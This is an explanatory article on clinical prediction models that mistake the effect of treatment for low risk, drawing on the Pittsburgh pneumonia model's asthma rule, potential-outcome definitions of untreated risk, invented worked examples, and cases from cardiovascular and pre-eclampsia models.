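# Clinical prediction models that mistake the effect of treatment for low risk

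## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that estimates the probability of a health outcome, such as death within a month, from a patient's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. Doctors use these models when deciding who needs a hospital bed, a drug or closer monitoring. The model's target treatment is the one they are deciding whether to give.

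Nearly all clinical prediction models learn from the records of patients who were already receiving care. If doctors know that a condition is dangerous and treat it promptly and effectively, patients with the condition may die less often than patients without it. In a model fitted to their records, the condition then becomes a reversed risk factor, meaning that it raises the patient's untreated risk (the probability of the outcome if the patient does not receive the target treatment) but lowers the risk that the model predicts. A hospital that relies on such a model to decide whom to treat may withhold the care that kept these patients alive.

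The best-known case comes from models that researchers in Pittsburgh built in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model had a rule that assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma, although the project's physicians considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The main published account is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project's neural networks.

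### Basic concepts

Developers fit a model to one group of patients, the training data, and then check its predictions on patients they kept out of the fitting, the test data. One thing they check is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. They usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). When the outcome is death, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

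Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand patients a 10% risk of death, about a hundred of them will die. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model does not change the ranking of patients or the AUC, but the model then predicts only half the deaths that occur.

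Many models do their arithmetic in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so an 11% risk of death corresponds to odds of 0.11/0.89, or about 0.12. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, in this case −2.09. On this scale −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, −1 to about 27% and 0 to exactly 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, builds up the log odds from a weight for each characteristic:

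log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

If x₁ is 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else, then b₁ is the amount asthma adds to the predicted log-odds. With an invented weight of −0.3, a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11% has log-odds of −2.39 instead of −2.09, which lowers the predicted risk to 8.4%. With a weight of +0.3, the predicted risk would be 14.3%.

### The Pittsburgh project and its data

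The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside a hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home. The treatment being decided on was therefore hospital admission. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the project brought together members of the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the project through a joint initiative with the Whitaker Foundation for research on cost-effective health care.

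Money was a large part of the motive. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating it cost more than $3 billion that year. Patients with mild pneumonia are also usually more comfortable at home, and a hospital stay has its own dangers, particularly for people with weak immune systems. The group imagined a doctor consulting the model when unsure about sending a patient home. Ideally, the model would need only a few findings, and the doctor could calculate the result on paper. The clinicians wanted the low-risk label to be reliable enough that only about 1% of the hospital patients who received it had died.

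The project's first dataset came from MediQual, which had collected hospital records to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. The records covered 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The PORT researchers selected 14,199 adults with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia who had come from home or a nursing home. They excluded patients with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinical experts then chose 46 characteristics that they knew or suspected were related to death from pneumonia, including age, asthma, cancer, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days. The researchers randomly assigned 9,847 patients to the training data, and 11.1% of them died. The other 4,352 patients formed the test data, and 10.4% of them died.

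MediQual's staff noted the most abnormal value of each finding during the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values may date from after treatment began. They also entered a zero whether a result was normal or missing from the chart. The most serious limitation of these records is that all 14,199 patients were inpatients, although the project's aim was to identify who could stay at home.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wrote in the project's main comparison of methods, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, that they had to assume a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated much the same assumption in 1995. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the ideal data would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but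 that such a trial would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They proposed instead to test any finished model in a trial where some doctors had access to it and others did not. If the physicians on the project were right about asthma, the assumption fails for asthma patients.

The 1997 comparison covered eight methods: logistic regression, a neural network, a rule learner, a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past patients, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods for learning networks of probabilistic dependence, and a kind of decision tree with gradual splits. The team sorted the test patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among those each model rated safest. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% had died, regardless of the model. Across the range the team examined, the error rates of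 all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a true difference between logistic regression and any one of the other methods.

### How the asthma rule arose

The rule learner was a program called RL, which searches for statements of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". One of its rules predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Another predicted death for patients whose systolic blood pressure was below 60. RL keeps a rule if the rule is strong enough on the training data and covers at least one patient whom the earlier rules missed. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, give the formula for strength that a later version of the program used:

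strength = (TP + 1)/(TP + FP + k)

TP is the number of training patients for whom the rule's prediction was right, FP is the number for whom it was wrong, and k is the number of possible outcomes, which is two when patients either live or die. A rule that predicts survival for 100 patients, of whom 95 survive, has a strength of 96/102, or 0.94. In the 1997 comparison, four runs of RL produced a total of 738 rules, and a second program picked smaller sets according to how heavily the team weighted each kind of error.

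A rule that links asthma to low risk can pass such a test because asthma patients survived more often than other patients, and the calculation does not include the reason they survived.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the rule appeared one night and that the team showed it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. They supposed that most pneumonia patients with a history of asthma went straight into hospital and possibly into intensive care. People with asthma also pay more attention to their breathing than other people do, so they probably seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive treatment together could have lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general.

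This explanation is plausible, but experienced clinicians gave it from judgement. Neither of Caruana's accounts reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care, how quickly they arrived or how their treatment differed from other patients'. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues state as fact that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, while the 2017 version keeps the doctors' "probably" and "possibly". Retellings tend to use the firmer wording and present the treatment effect as a finding.

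Caruana and colleagues do not identify the dataset on which RL learned the rule, but they found the same asthma pattern when they fitted a new model to the 14,199 inpatients. Admission to hospital cannot explain the pattern there, since every patient was admitted. Hospitals may have treated the asthma patients earlier or more intensively, or the pattern may have another cause, such as doctors admitting asthma patients with milder pneumonia.

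### What the team inferred about the neural network

The team would have preferred to test the neural network in practice because it was the most accurate model. A neural network passes its inputs through one or more layers of simple computing units, each of which takes a weighted sum of what it receives and transforms it. The network in the 1997 comparison had 63 inputs, eight units in its middle layer and about 600 weights. The effect of asthma on a prediction depends on many of these weights and on the patient's other characteristics. Cooper and colleagues had already pointed out in 1997 that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the training data lack.

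The team inferred that the network had also learned to link asthma with survival. It had learned from the same records as the rule learner, with asthma among its inputs, and a more accurate model had presumably picked up a link that a cruder method could find. Caruana and colleagues call this certain in the 2015 account, but in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure". The inference seems very likely to be correct, and it is supported by the fact that logistic regression had learned the same link. But neither account describes a direct check, such as running the same patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without.

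The size of the network's advantage in accuracy is less clear than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues report that the network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and was ahead by about 0.02 on the other. The smaller gap is for the 14,199 inpatients. The larger one matches the figures Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 for a second group of patients, whom the PORT team had enrolled itself.

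| | MediQual records | PORT cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all inpatients | 2,287, inpatients and outpatients |
| Source | 78 US hospitals, 1987–88 | five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, 1991–94 |
| Training and test data | 9,847 and 4,352 | 1,601 and 686 |
| Outcome | death in hospital | death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock |
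| AUC, network against logistic regression | network ahead by about 0.02 | 0.863 against 0.774 |

Part of the wide gap in the PORT cohort arose because logistic regression performed poorly. Its AUC fell from 0.829 with 800 training patients to 0.774 with all 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of selecting variables was the cause. On the same test patients, the rule learner reached 0.851, which did not differ significantly from the network's 0.863. Choosing a readable model would therefore probably have lowered the AUC by closer to 0.02 or 0.03 than 0.09.

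In the PORT cohort, a patient who went into intensive care with respiratory failure counted as having had a dire outcome, even if intensive care saved the patient's life. Some of the asthma patients whose survival would have made asthma look protective in the MediQual records would therefore have counted as having had bad outcomes in the PORT cohort. The network with the AUC of 0.86 may still have had the asthma error, but there is less reason to assume that it did.

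### Why the team set the network aside

The team decided against using the network on patients, even though Caruana and colleagues list several remedies it could have tried for the asthma problem: retraining without the asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling the asthma patients in the training data as if they had died. The team knew about the problem only because another, more readable model had exposed it. The network was more accurate than that model's rules, so it had perhaps learned further patterns that the rules did not contain, and some of these might be equally dangerous. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively and the women do well, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Nobody on the project could list such patterns in the network,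 so the team could not tell when the repairs were complete.

Caruana and colleagues later found some support for this worry when they fitted an interpretable additive model to the MediQual records. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death.

The team withdrew the network before it had guided anyone's care, so it harmed no patients, though people sometimes retell the story as a case of an algorithm that sent asthma patients home. The project had hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would help decide whom to admit, and the network was a strong candidate. The case is evidence that a model can learn a dangerous pattern from accurate records, but it does not show how often such models reach the clinic or what they do there.

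The team chose models that people could read, in particular logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a negative weight on one characteristic, which anyone could see. The team could use the physicians' knowledge of asthma to correct the model directly, by changing that weight to zero or a positive number. The network had no comparable weight that they could change.

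The MediQual records did lead to a clinical tool, the Pneumonia Severity Index. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived the index from the same 14,199 inpatients. The index is based on a logistic regression model and uses 20 characteristics to sort patients into five risk classes. Michael Fine was also a member of the Pittsburgh project.

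The researchers did not give up on neural networks altogether. In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues presented a network as the best of eleven models for the PORT cohort. Hospitals had admitted 59.2% of the 686 test patients, while the network recommended admitting 42.6%. The paper estimated that if doctors followed the network, the same reduction across all pneumonia patients in US emergency departments would save about 1.5 billion dollars a year at 1994 prices. Safety seemed no worse. Of the 394 patients for whom the network recommended home treatment, five (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with five of the 280 patients (1.8%) whom doctors had treated at home.

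But 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues assumed that these patients would have done equally well at home, but acknowledged that they did not know this and called for an experimental study before anyone relied on the estimate.

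## Deciding which risk the model must predict

Cooper and colleagues had to make that assumption because the network estimated how patients would fare under the care doctors had been giving them, whereas a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know how that patient would fare at home. Developers can catch such a mismatch before fitting a model by writing down the decision and working out which risk it depends on.

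### Writing down the decision

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, recommend that developers decide which risk a model must predict while they are planning it, and that they tell users what they decided. They call the written description of this risk a prediction estimand. An estimand is the exact quantity that a calculation should estimate. The description specifies the patients, the moment of prediction, the outcome and the period over which it counts, the characteristics that go into the model, and the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold. Existing reporting standards for prediction models cover all of these except the treatment conditions.

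Most of these items follow from the decision the model is meant to inform. The patients should be those for whom every treatment option is possible and doctors actually have to choose. The model should predict risk at the time of that choice, using only characteristics that doctors can know by then and that treatment has not yet altered. By these criteria, the MediQual records were a poor match for the Pittsburgh project's decision.

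| | What the admission decision needed | What the MediQual records supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | adults with pneumonia who could go home or into hospital | adults already in hospital |
| Moment of prediction | when the doctor decides on admission | up to 48 hours after admission |
| Outcome | death, wherever it happens | death in hospital within 60 days |
| Treatment condition | care at home | hospital care in 1987–88 |

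Patients who left hospital alive counted as survivors, whatever happened to them afterwards. Cooper and colleagues also pointed out that, besides the risk of death, a doctor would have to weigh likely complications, recovery time, whether the patient had family at home to help, and what the patient wanted. Better hospital records could have narrowed most of these gaps, though not the difference in treatment.

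"Hospital care" is vague, since it can mean anything from a night of observation to weeks on a ventilator. A developer who names "admission" as the target treatment should specify what care the patients would receive once admitted.

Developers often do not specify which treatment condition their predicted risk assumes. Slides from van Geloven's seminar for VicBiostat, an Australian biostatistics group, cite a review of COVID-19 prediction models in which 64% of papers recommended their model for treatment decisions. Van Geloven then asks what "underlying risk" means in such recommendations. It could be the risk if a patient never receives treatment or the risk under the current treatment strategy.

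### Notation for the two risks

Statisticians distinguish these risks using potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, let A be 1 if the patient receives the target treatment and 0 otherwise, and let X be the patient's characteristics known at the time of prediction. Each patient also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Someone who would survive in hospital but die at home has Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. The records contain only Y(1) for patients who received the treatment and only Y(0) for patients who did not.

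Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "among patients with", the untreated risk is

P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

and the risk under current care is

P(Y = 1 | X)

The first is the share of patients with characteristics X who would die if none of them received the treatment. Some of these patients did receive the treatment, and for them the records do not show Y(0), the outcome without treatment. The second is the share who died under whatever treatment they received. An ordinary prediction model estimates the second.

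A model can also predict the risk under treatment, P(Y(1) = 1 | X). Van Geloven and colleagues would ideally give doctor and patient the risks both with and without treatment, since the difference between them is the effect of the treatment. Sometimes one of these risks is enough to make a decision. If the untreated risk is very low, treatment may be unnecessary however well it works, and if the prognosis is poor even with treatment, the patient may prefer to go without. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) places models that predict a separate risk for each treatment option between ordinary risk models and methods that search directly for the treatment policy with the best average outcome.

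### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital sees 10,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,000 have asthma. The target treatment is intensive care. Without it, 20% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die. Intensive care cuts every patient's risk to a quarter, to 5% for those with asthma and 2.5% for the others. The doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they give intensive care to 90% of the patients with asthma and 20% of the others.

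| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Received intensive care | 900, of whom 45 died | 1,800, of whom 45 died |
| Did not receive it | 100, of whom 20 died | 7,200, of whom 720 died |
| Risk under current care | 65/1,000 = 6.5% | 765/9,000 = 8.5% |
| Untreated risk | 20% | 10% |

A model that learns from these records how asthma relates to risk will predict 6.5% for patients with asthma and 8.5% for everyone else. Both figures are exactly right as predictions of risk under current care, and the model's AUC on such patients is slightly above 0.5. But ranking patients by these figures to decide who needs intensive care would put patients with asthma last, although they need it more.

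Suppose the hospital sends home every patient whose predicted risk is below 7%, and nobody at home receives intensive care. The 1,000 asthma patients, the group with the lowest predicted risk, all go home, and 200 of them die instead of 65.

The model's figure for asthma is then also wrong as a forecast, because 20% of the patients it describes now die. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. When doctors act on predictions, they change patients' treatment, which may invalidate predictions that held under the old treatment.

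### When treatment reverses the order

Let u be the untreated risk in a group, t the share of the group that receives the treatment, and r the relative risk, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Treated patients die at a rate of ru and untreated patients at a rate of u, so the risk under current care is

t × ru + (1 − t) × u = u(1 − t(1 − r))

The factor in brackets is the fraction of the group's untreated risk that still appears in the records. For the asthma patients it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.325, and for the others it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.85.

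Give the group with the dangerous condition the subscript 1 and the group without it the subscript 0, so that u₁ is larger than u₀. The condition becomes a reversed risk factor when

u₁(1 − t₁(1 − r)) < u₀(1 − t₀(1 − r))

Dividing both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

u₁/u₀ < (1 − t₀(1 − r))/(1 − t₁(1 − r))

In the example, asthma doubles the untreated risk and the right-hand side is about 2.6, so the order reverses. If doctors treated the same share of both groups, the right-hand side would be 1 and the order could not reverse, though the model would still understate both untreated risks. The right-hand side can never exceed 1/r, its value when everyone with the condition receives treatment and nobody else does. A treatment that halves the risk therefore cannot reverse the order if the condition more than doubles the risk. Reversal requires an effective treatment and a large difference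 between the shares of the two groups that receive it. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the order reverses only if doctors treat more than 77% of the asthma patients.

Weaker treatments shrink the apparent difference between the groups without reversing it. In the next table, 90% of one group and 20% of the other still receive intensive care, and only the effect of that care varies.

| Relative risk with treatment | Observed risk with asthma | Observed risk without asthma | Ratio |
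|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 15.5% | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 9% | 1.2 |
| 0.375 | 8.75% | 8.75% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 8.5% | 0.8 |

These cases are harder to notice. The asthma rule surprised the Pittsburgh researchers, so they asked the physicians about it. If intensive care only halved the risk of death, asthma would appear in the model as a modest risk factor, and a physician reading it might see nothing odd. If the relative risk with treatment were 0.375, asthma would seem not to matter, and a developer might drop it from the model. The harm can still be large. Suppose treatment halves the risk and doctors withhold it from patients whose predicted risk is below 12%. Asthma patients have a predicted risk of 11% but an untreated risk of 20%, so they lose the treatment and 90 more of them die.

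The formula simplifies by assuming that the treatment has the same relative effect in both groups and that, within each group, how ill patients are does not affect whom doctors treat. Doctors usually treat the sicker patients first, so a developer cannot calculate u and r directly from the death rates of treated and untreated patients. The formula also cannot confirm the physicians' explanation of the Pittsburgh pattern, because t and r are unknown in that case.

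### Causal blind spots

A simple adjustment to ordinary records may not give a developer the untreated risk that the decision requires. In the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, van Geloven and colleagues review the usual ways of handling treatment and find that each can mislead. They call it a causal blind spot when a user mistakes a prediction for the answer to a "what if" question.

One approach is to include the treatment among the model's inputs and set it to "no". The PREDICT model, developed from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and has an input for blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.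 People who take the medication have often had high blood pressure diagnosed in the past, which raises their risk, and the model has no input for that history. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The lower estimate therefore does not mean that she would be safer without her tablets.

Setting the treatment input to "no" gives P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X), the risk among people with characteristics X who were not treated. This equals the untreated risk, P(Y(0) = 1 | X), only if treated and untreated people with the same X are otherwise comparable.

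The way patients enter the data can have a similar effect. Several models of patients with heart conditions have found lower mortality among obese patients. Obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so patients who developed one without being obese may more often have had a more dangerous cause, perhaps a genetic one. Gaining weight would not remove that cause. Models can also mislead by including a consequence of the exposure. One analysis of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom suggested that smokers had a lower hazard of dying from COVID-19, partly, it seems, because the model also included respiratory diseases that smoking causes and so attributed some of the harm of smoking to them. The analysts had warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding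 policies.

Another approach is to fit the model only to patients who did not receive the treatment, or only to those who did. For the woman in the PREDICT example, a model fitted only to people without medication would again give about 11%, because it would be based on the same relatively healthy people. Fitting models only to treated patients is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Every study used only patients who had received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. The developers of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, likewise used only patients who had undergone surgery, although some people suggested it could help doctors decide whether to operate. Such models provide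 little information about patients whom surgeons would have turned away.

The last approach is to ignore treatment, as the Pittsburgh models did, and predict the risk under current care. Van Geloven and colleagues cite the asthma case as a warning, then discuss QRISK3, a model that doctors in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. QRISK3 predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and its developers ignored statins and other treatments that people started during that time. Treatment that starts after the prediction and before the outcome is called treatment drop-in. A person may have a low predicted risk because similar people later began taking statins, so a low prediction does not establish that the person can do without them.

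The PREDICT figures demonstrate the problem directly, since anyone can enter the same values and see the risk fall. The article by van Geloven and colleagues proposes plausible causes for the obesity and smoking results but does not test them. It also does not estimate how often doctors act on such misreadings or how many patients are harmed.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Developers must also decide how to count treatment that starts after the prediction, known as treatment drop-in. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four ways to do so, each of which defines a different risk. The invented example shows how much these risks can differ, if we assume that intensive care begins after the prediction and before any of the treated patients die.

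| Strategy | What it counts | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | death, with or without treatment | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Composite | death or the start of treatment | 92% | 28% |
| While untreated | death before treatment starts | 2% | 8% |
| Hypothetical | death if nobody ever started treatment | 20% | 10% |

The while-untreated risk suits patients waiting for a liver transplant, who want to know their chance of dying before they receive one. A composite makes sense when the treatment almost certainly prevented an imminent event, as when surgeons reopen a blocked artery that would otherwise have caused a heart attack. The outcome in the PORT cohort was partly a composite, since it counted intensive care for respiratory failure as well as death.

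A composite would put the asthma patients at the top of the list, but most of their 92% risk reflects the doctors' habit of giving them intensive care. If doctors stopped doing so, the composite risk would fall to 20% while deaths rose from 65 to 200. Van Geloven and colleagues concluded in 2020 that only the hypothetical risk, the risk without treatment, can inform a decision to start the treatment. The other three risks stay accurate only where doctors keep treating patients much as they did in the original data.

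### When risk under current care is the right quantity

Some users don't intend to change anyone's treatment. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict deaths among pneumonia patients to set prices and decide how much to put aside for survivors' future care. The insurer should want a model in which asthma lowers the risk, because asthma patients do die less often under the care they receive. In the invented example, such a model correctly forecasts 830 deaths. A model of untreated risk would forecast 1,100, and the insurer would put aside too little for survivors. Caruana concludes that whether what such a model has learned is right or wrong depends on what people use it for.

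Even the insurer's predictions depend on care staying the same. According to the 2020 paper, the share of patients who start treatment must be similar to that in the original data in every subgroup the model distinguishes. If a bed shortage meant that only half of the asthma patients received intensive care, 125 of the asthma patients would die instead of the 65 the insurer expected.

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that follow patients over time, makes the same distinction between uses. Such models can be excellent at prognosis under observed care and still fail when used to predict the effect of an intervention.

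Risk under current care can also help with some treatment decisions. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend this use in a reply to Krishnadas and colleagues, who had argued that prediction models may be useless or harmful unless they capture causes. Their arguments also bear on the *Annals* article, though the reply does not address it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that a patient at high risk despite standard treatment may benefit from extra care. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending within a year among people with severe mental illness. Clinicians can use it to choose people for further assessment, more frequent visits or treatment for substance misuse.

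Van Geloven and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that a model of current care does not predict risk under the extra treatment, so nobody knows whether or how much a high-risk patient would benefit from it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues would rely on evidence that the extra treatment works on average. This seems reasonable if its relative effect is similar across patients and everyone keeps the care they already have. Suppose the hospital in the invented example acquires a new drug that cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, whatever other care a patient receives. The drug would prevent 13 deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma and 17 per 1,000 without it. The model therefore correctly gives patients without asthma priority for the new drug, even though using it to decide whom to send home would have led to deaths among patients with asthma.

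The two groups disagree less about decisions to withhold care or to choose between treatments. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that these decisions call for a prediction under intervention, a prediction of what would happen if a stated treatment were given or withheld. But they caution that making such a prediction from observational records requires strong, untestable assumptions, above all that the records include every characteristic that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Checking the finished model is also difficult, because no patient's outcome can be observed both with and without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that developers must state and justify these assumptions. Randomised trials avoid much of the problem, but many are small and exclude the kinds of patients doctors see every day. Methods for observational data exist, though the accuracy of the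 models in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), for instance, depends on the quality of the treatment-effect estimates they use.

These difficulties do not make risk under current care a safer substitute for untreated risk. By the formula above, the two are equal only if nobody in the group received the treatment or the treatment had no effect. A developer who treats them as equal is also making an assumption, one that the physicians in the pneumonia case had good reason to think false. In a preprint of the *Annals* article, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) raised an option for developers who cannot credibly estimate untreated risk, which is to keep the model out of treatment decisions and use it for purposes such as planning care or offering patients psychological support.

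## Finding where treatment entered the data

How far a model's predictions fall below the untreated risk depends on who received the treatment, when they started it and how well it worked. Developers should find out these details before they fit a model, because they cannot recover them from the model afterwards. A reviewer can do the same for a published model if its developers described their data in enough detail.

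### Drawing a timeline

The developer can begin by drawing a typical patient's course as a line, from the first symptoms to the end of the period in which the outcome counts. The developer then marks when the patient entered the dataset, when the model would make its prediction, and when staff measured each predictor. For the MediQual pneumonia records, the prediction belongs at the admission decision, before patients entered the dataset and before staff took the measurements.

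The next step is to place treatments on the timeline. A treatment already in use at the time of prediction can change the predictors as well as the outcome. Someone with a systolic blood pressure of 130 on tablets might have a pressure of 160 without them, and a model that includes only the reading cannot distinguish this person from someone whose pressure is 130 without tablets. Treatment that starts after the prediction, called treatment drop-in, changes only the outcome. Treatment decisions can also determine who appears in the dataset, as they did in the MediQual records.

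The list should include everything that lowers the risk of the outcome, even changes that patients make themselves, such as giving up smoking. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) divides these treatments into guided treatments, which are the model's target treatments, and background treatments, which patients receive anyway. Its example is a model that predicts death within six months among patients with end-stage kidney disease, to help decide who should receive a transplant. In the data, all patients started haemodialysis after enrolment and some also received a transplant. Haemodialysis is a background treatment and needs no correction as long as future patients will receive it too. The transplants do need correction, because the model should predict what happens without them. The model's predictions will be too low at a hospital that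 cannot offer haemodialysis.

For each treatment on the list, the developer records how many patients received it, when they started or stopped, and why. The reason determines which predictors the treatment distorts. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so treatment is unrelated to the patients' characteristics. In ordinary care, doctors often treat patients because of the same measurements that go into the model. Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016) give the example of high blood pressure in *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*. Doctors prescribe tablets because of high readings, and the tablets prevent some heart attacks and strokes, so high blood pressure looks less dangerous in the data than it is.

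According to *The treatment paradox*, an online guide from a project on birth outcomes, this kind of distortion requires a predictor that is strongly related to the outcome and whose presence triggers an effective treatment. Developers can check treatment records to see whether the predictor triggers treatment. The guide cites a study by Uffen and colleagues, who examined whether qSOFA, a bedside score recorded at the start, influenced the treatment patients received in their first 24 hours in hospital. The predictor's relation to the outcome is harder to check because treatment may already have weakened or reversed it in the data. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as physicians' knowledge or patients who did not receive the treatment.

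Finally, the developer marks which treatment information is missing. An empty field for a drug may mean that the patient did not take it or that nobody asked, and software often codes both as "no". If start dates are missing, the developer cannot separate treatment already in place at prediction from treatment started afterwards (drop-in).

### Blood pressure in pre-eclampsia

Pre-eclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy that usually involves high blood pressure and protein in the urine, and it can damage the mother's organs. Only delivery cures it, but delivering early is risky for the baby. Doctors therefore try to predict which women will develop serious complications. Meanwhile, they give antihypertensives to lower blood pressure and magnesium sulphate to prevent seizures, and they deliver the baby early if the danger seems too great.

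One of the best-known models is fullPIERS, which von Dadelszen, Payne and colleagues (2011) presented in *Prediction of adverse maternal outcomes in pre-eclampsia*. They followed 2,023 women in Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom, of whom 106 had a serious complication within 48 hours of becoming eligible for the study. On its own, blood pressure predicted these complications moderately well. Each additional 10 mmHg of systolic pressure multiplied the odds by about 1.3, and the AUC was 0.65. But the final model leaves out blood pressure and uses the length of the pregnancy, chest pain or breathlessness, blood oxygen and three blood tests.

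*Prediction models in obstetrics* (Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues, 2016) calls the likely cause a treatment paradox. Cheong-See sets out the argument in her thesis, *Predictors for adverse maternal and fetal outcomes in high risk pregnancy* (2016). Doctors treat severe high blood pressure because it is a known danger in pregnancy, and the treatment can hide the link between high blood pressure and complications in the data. If doctors then use a model that leaves out blood pressure to decide on treatment, they may overlook women whose pressure is high.

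Von Dadelszen and colleagues suggested that blood pressure might have dropped out of their model because it was the one feature of the illness that doctors could treat. They also offered a purely statistical reason, that other variables carried more independent information. For repeated measurements, the analysis used the worst value before the complication or before the end of the 48 hours, so predictors and outcomes came from the same period and some values could date from after treatment began. The entry criteria also weakened the link between blood pressure and complications, whatever treatment the women received. Most women qualified through high blood pressure, but a few qualified through HELLP syndrome, a severe form of the illness that affects the blood and liver. Of the 52 women who had HELLP without high blood pressure or protein in the urine, 23 (44%) had a complication at some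 point, compared with 12% of the others.

A related model, miniPIERS, partly tests the treatment explanation. Payne, Hutcheon and colleagues developed it for places without a laboratory, so they did not consider blood tests as predictors (*A Risk Prediction Model for the Assessment and Triage of Women*, 2014). Their data came from 2,081 women in Brazil, Fiji, Pakistan, South Africa and Uganda. Over 90% of the women received antihypertensives, yet *Preventing deaths due to the hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* lists systolic pressure among the model's final predictors. This suggests that the blood tests in fullPIERS may have displaced blood pressure. But it does not rule out the treatment paradox, because when doctors treat nearly everyone, women with higher and lower pressure get similar treatment, which hides less of the difference in their risks.

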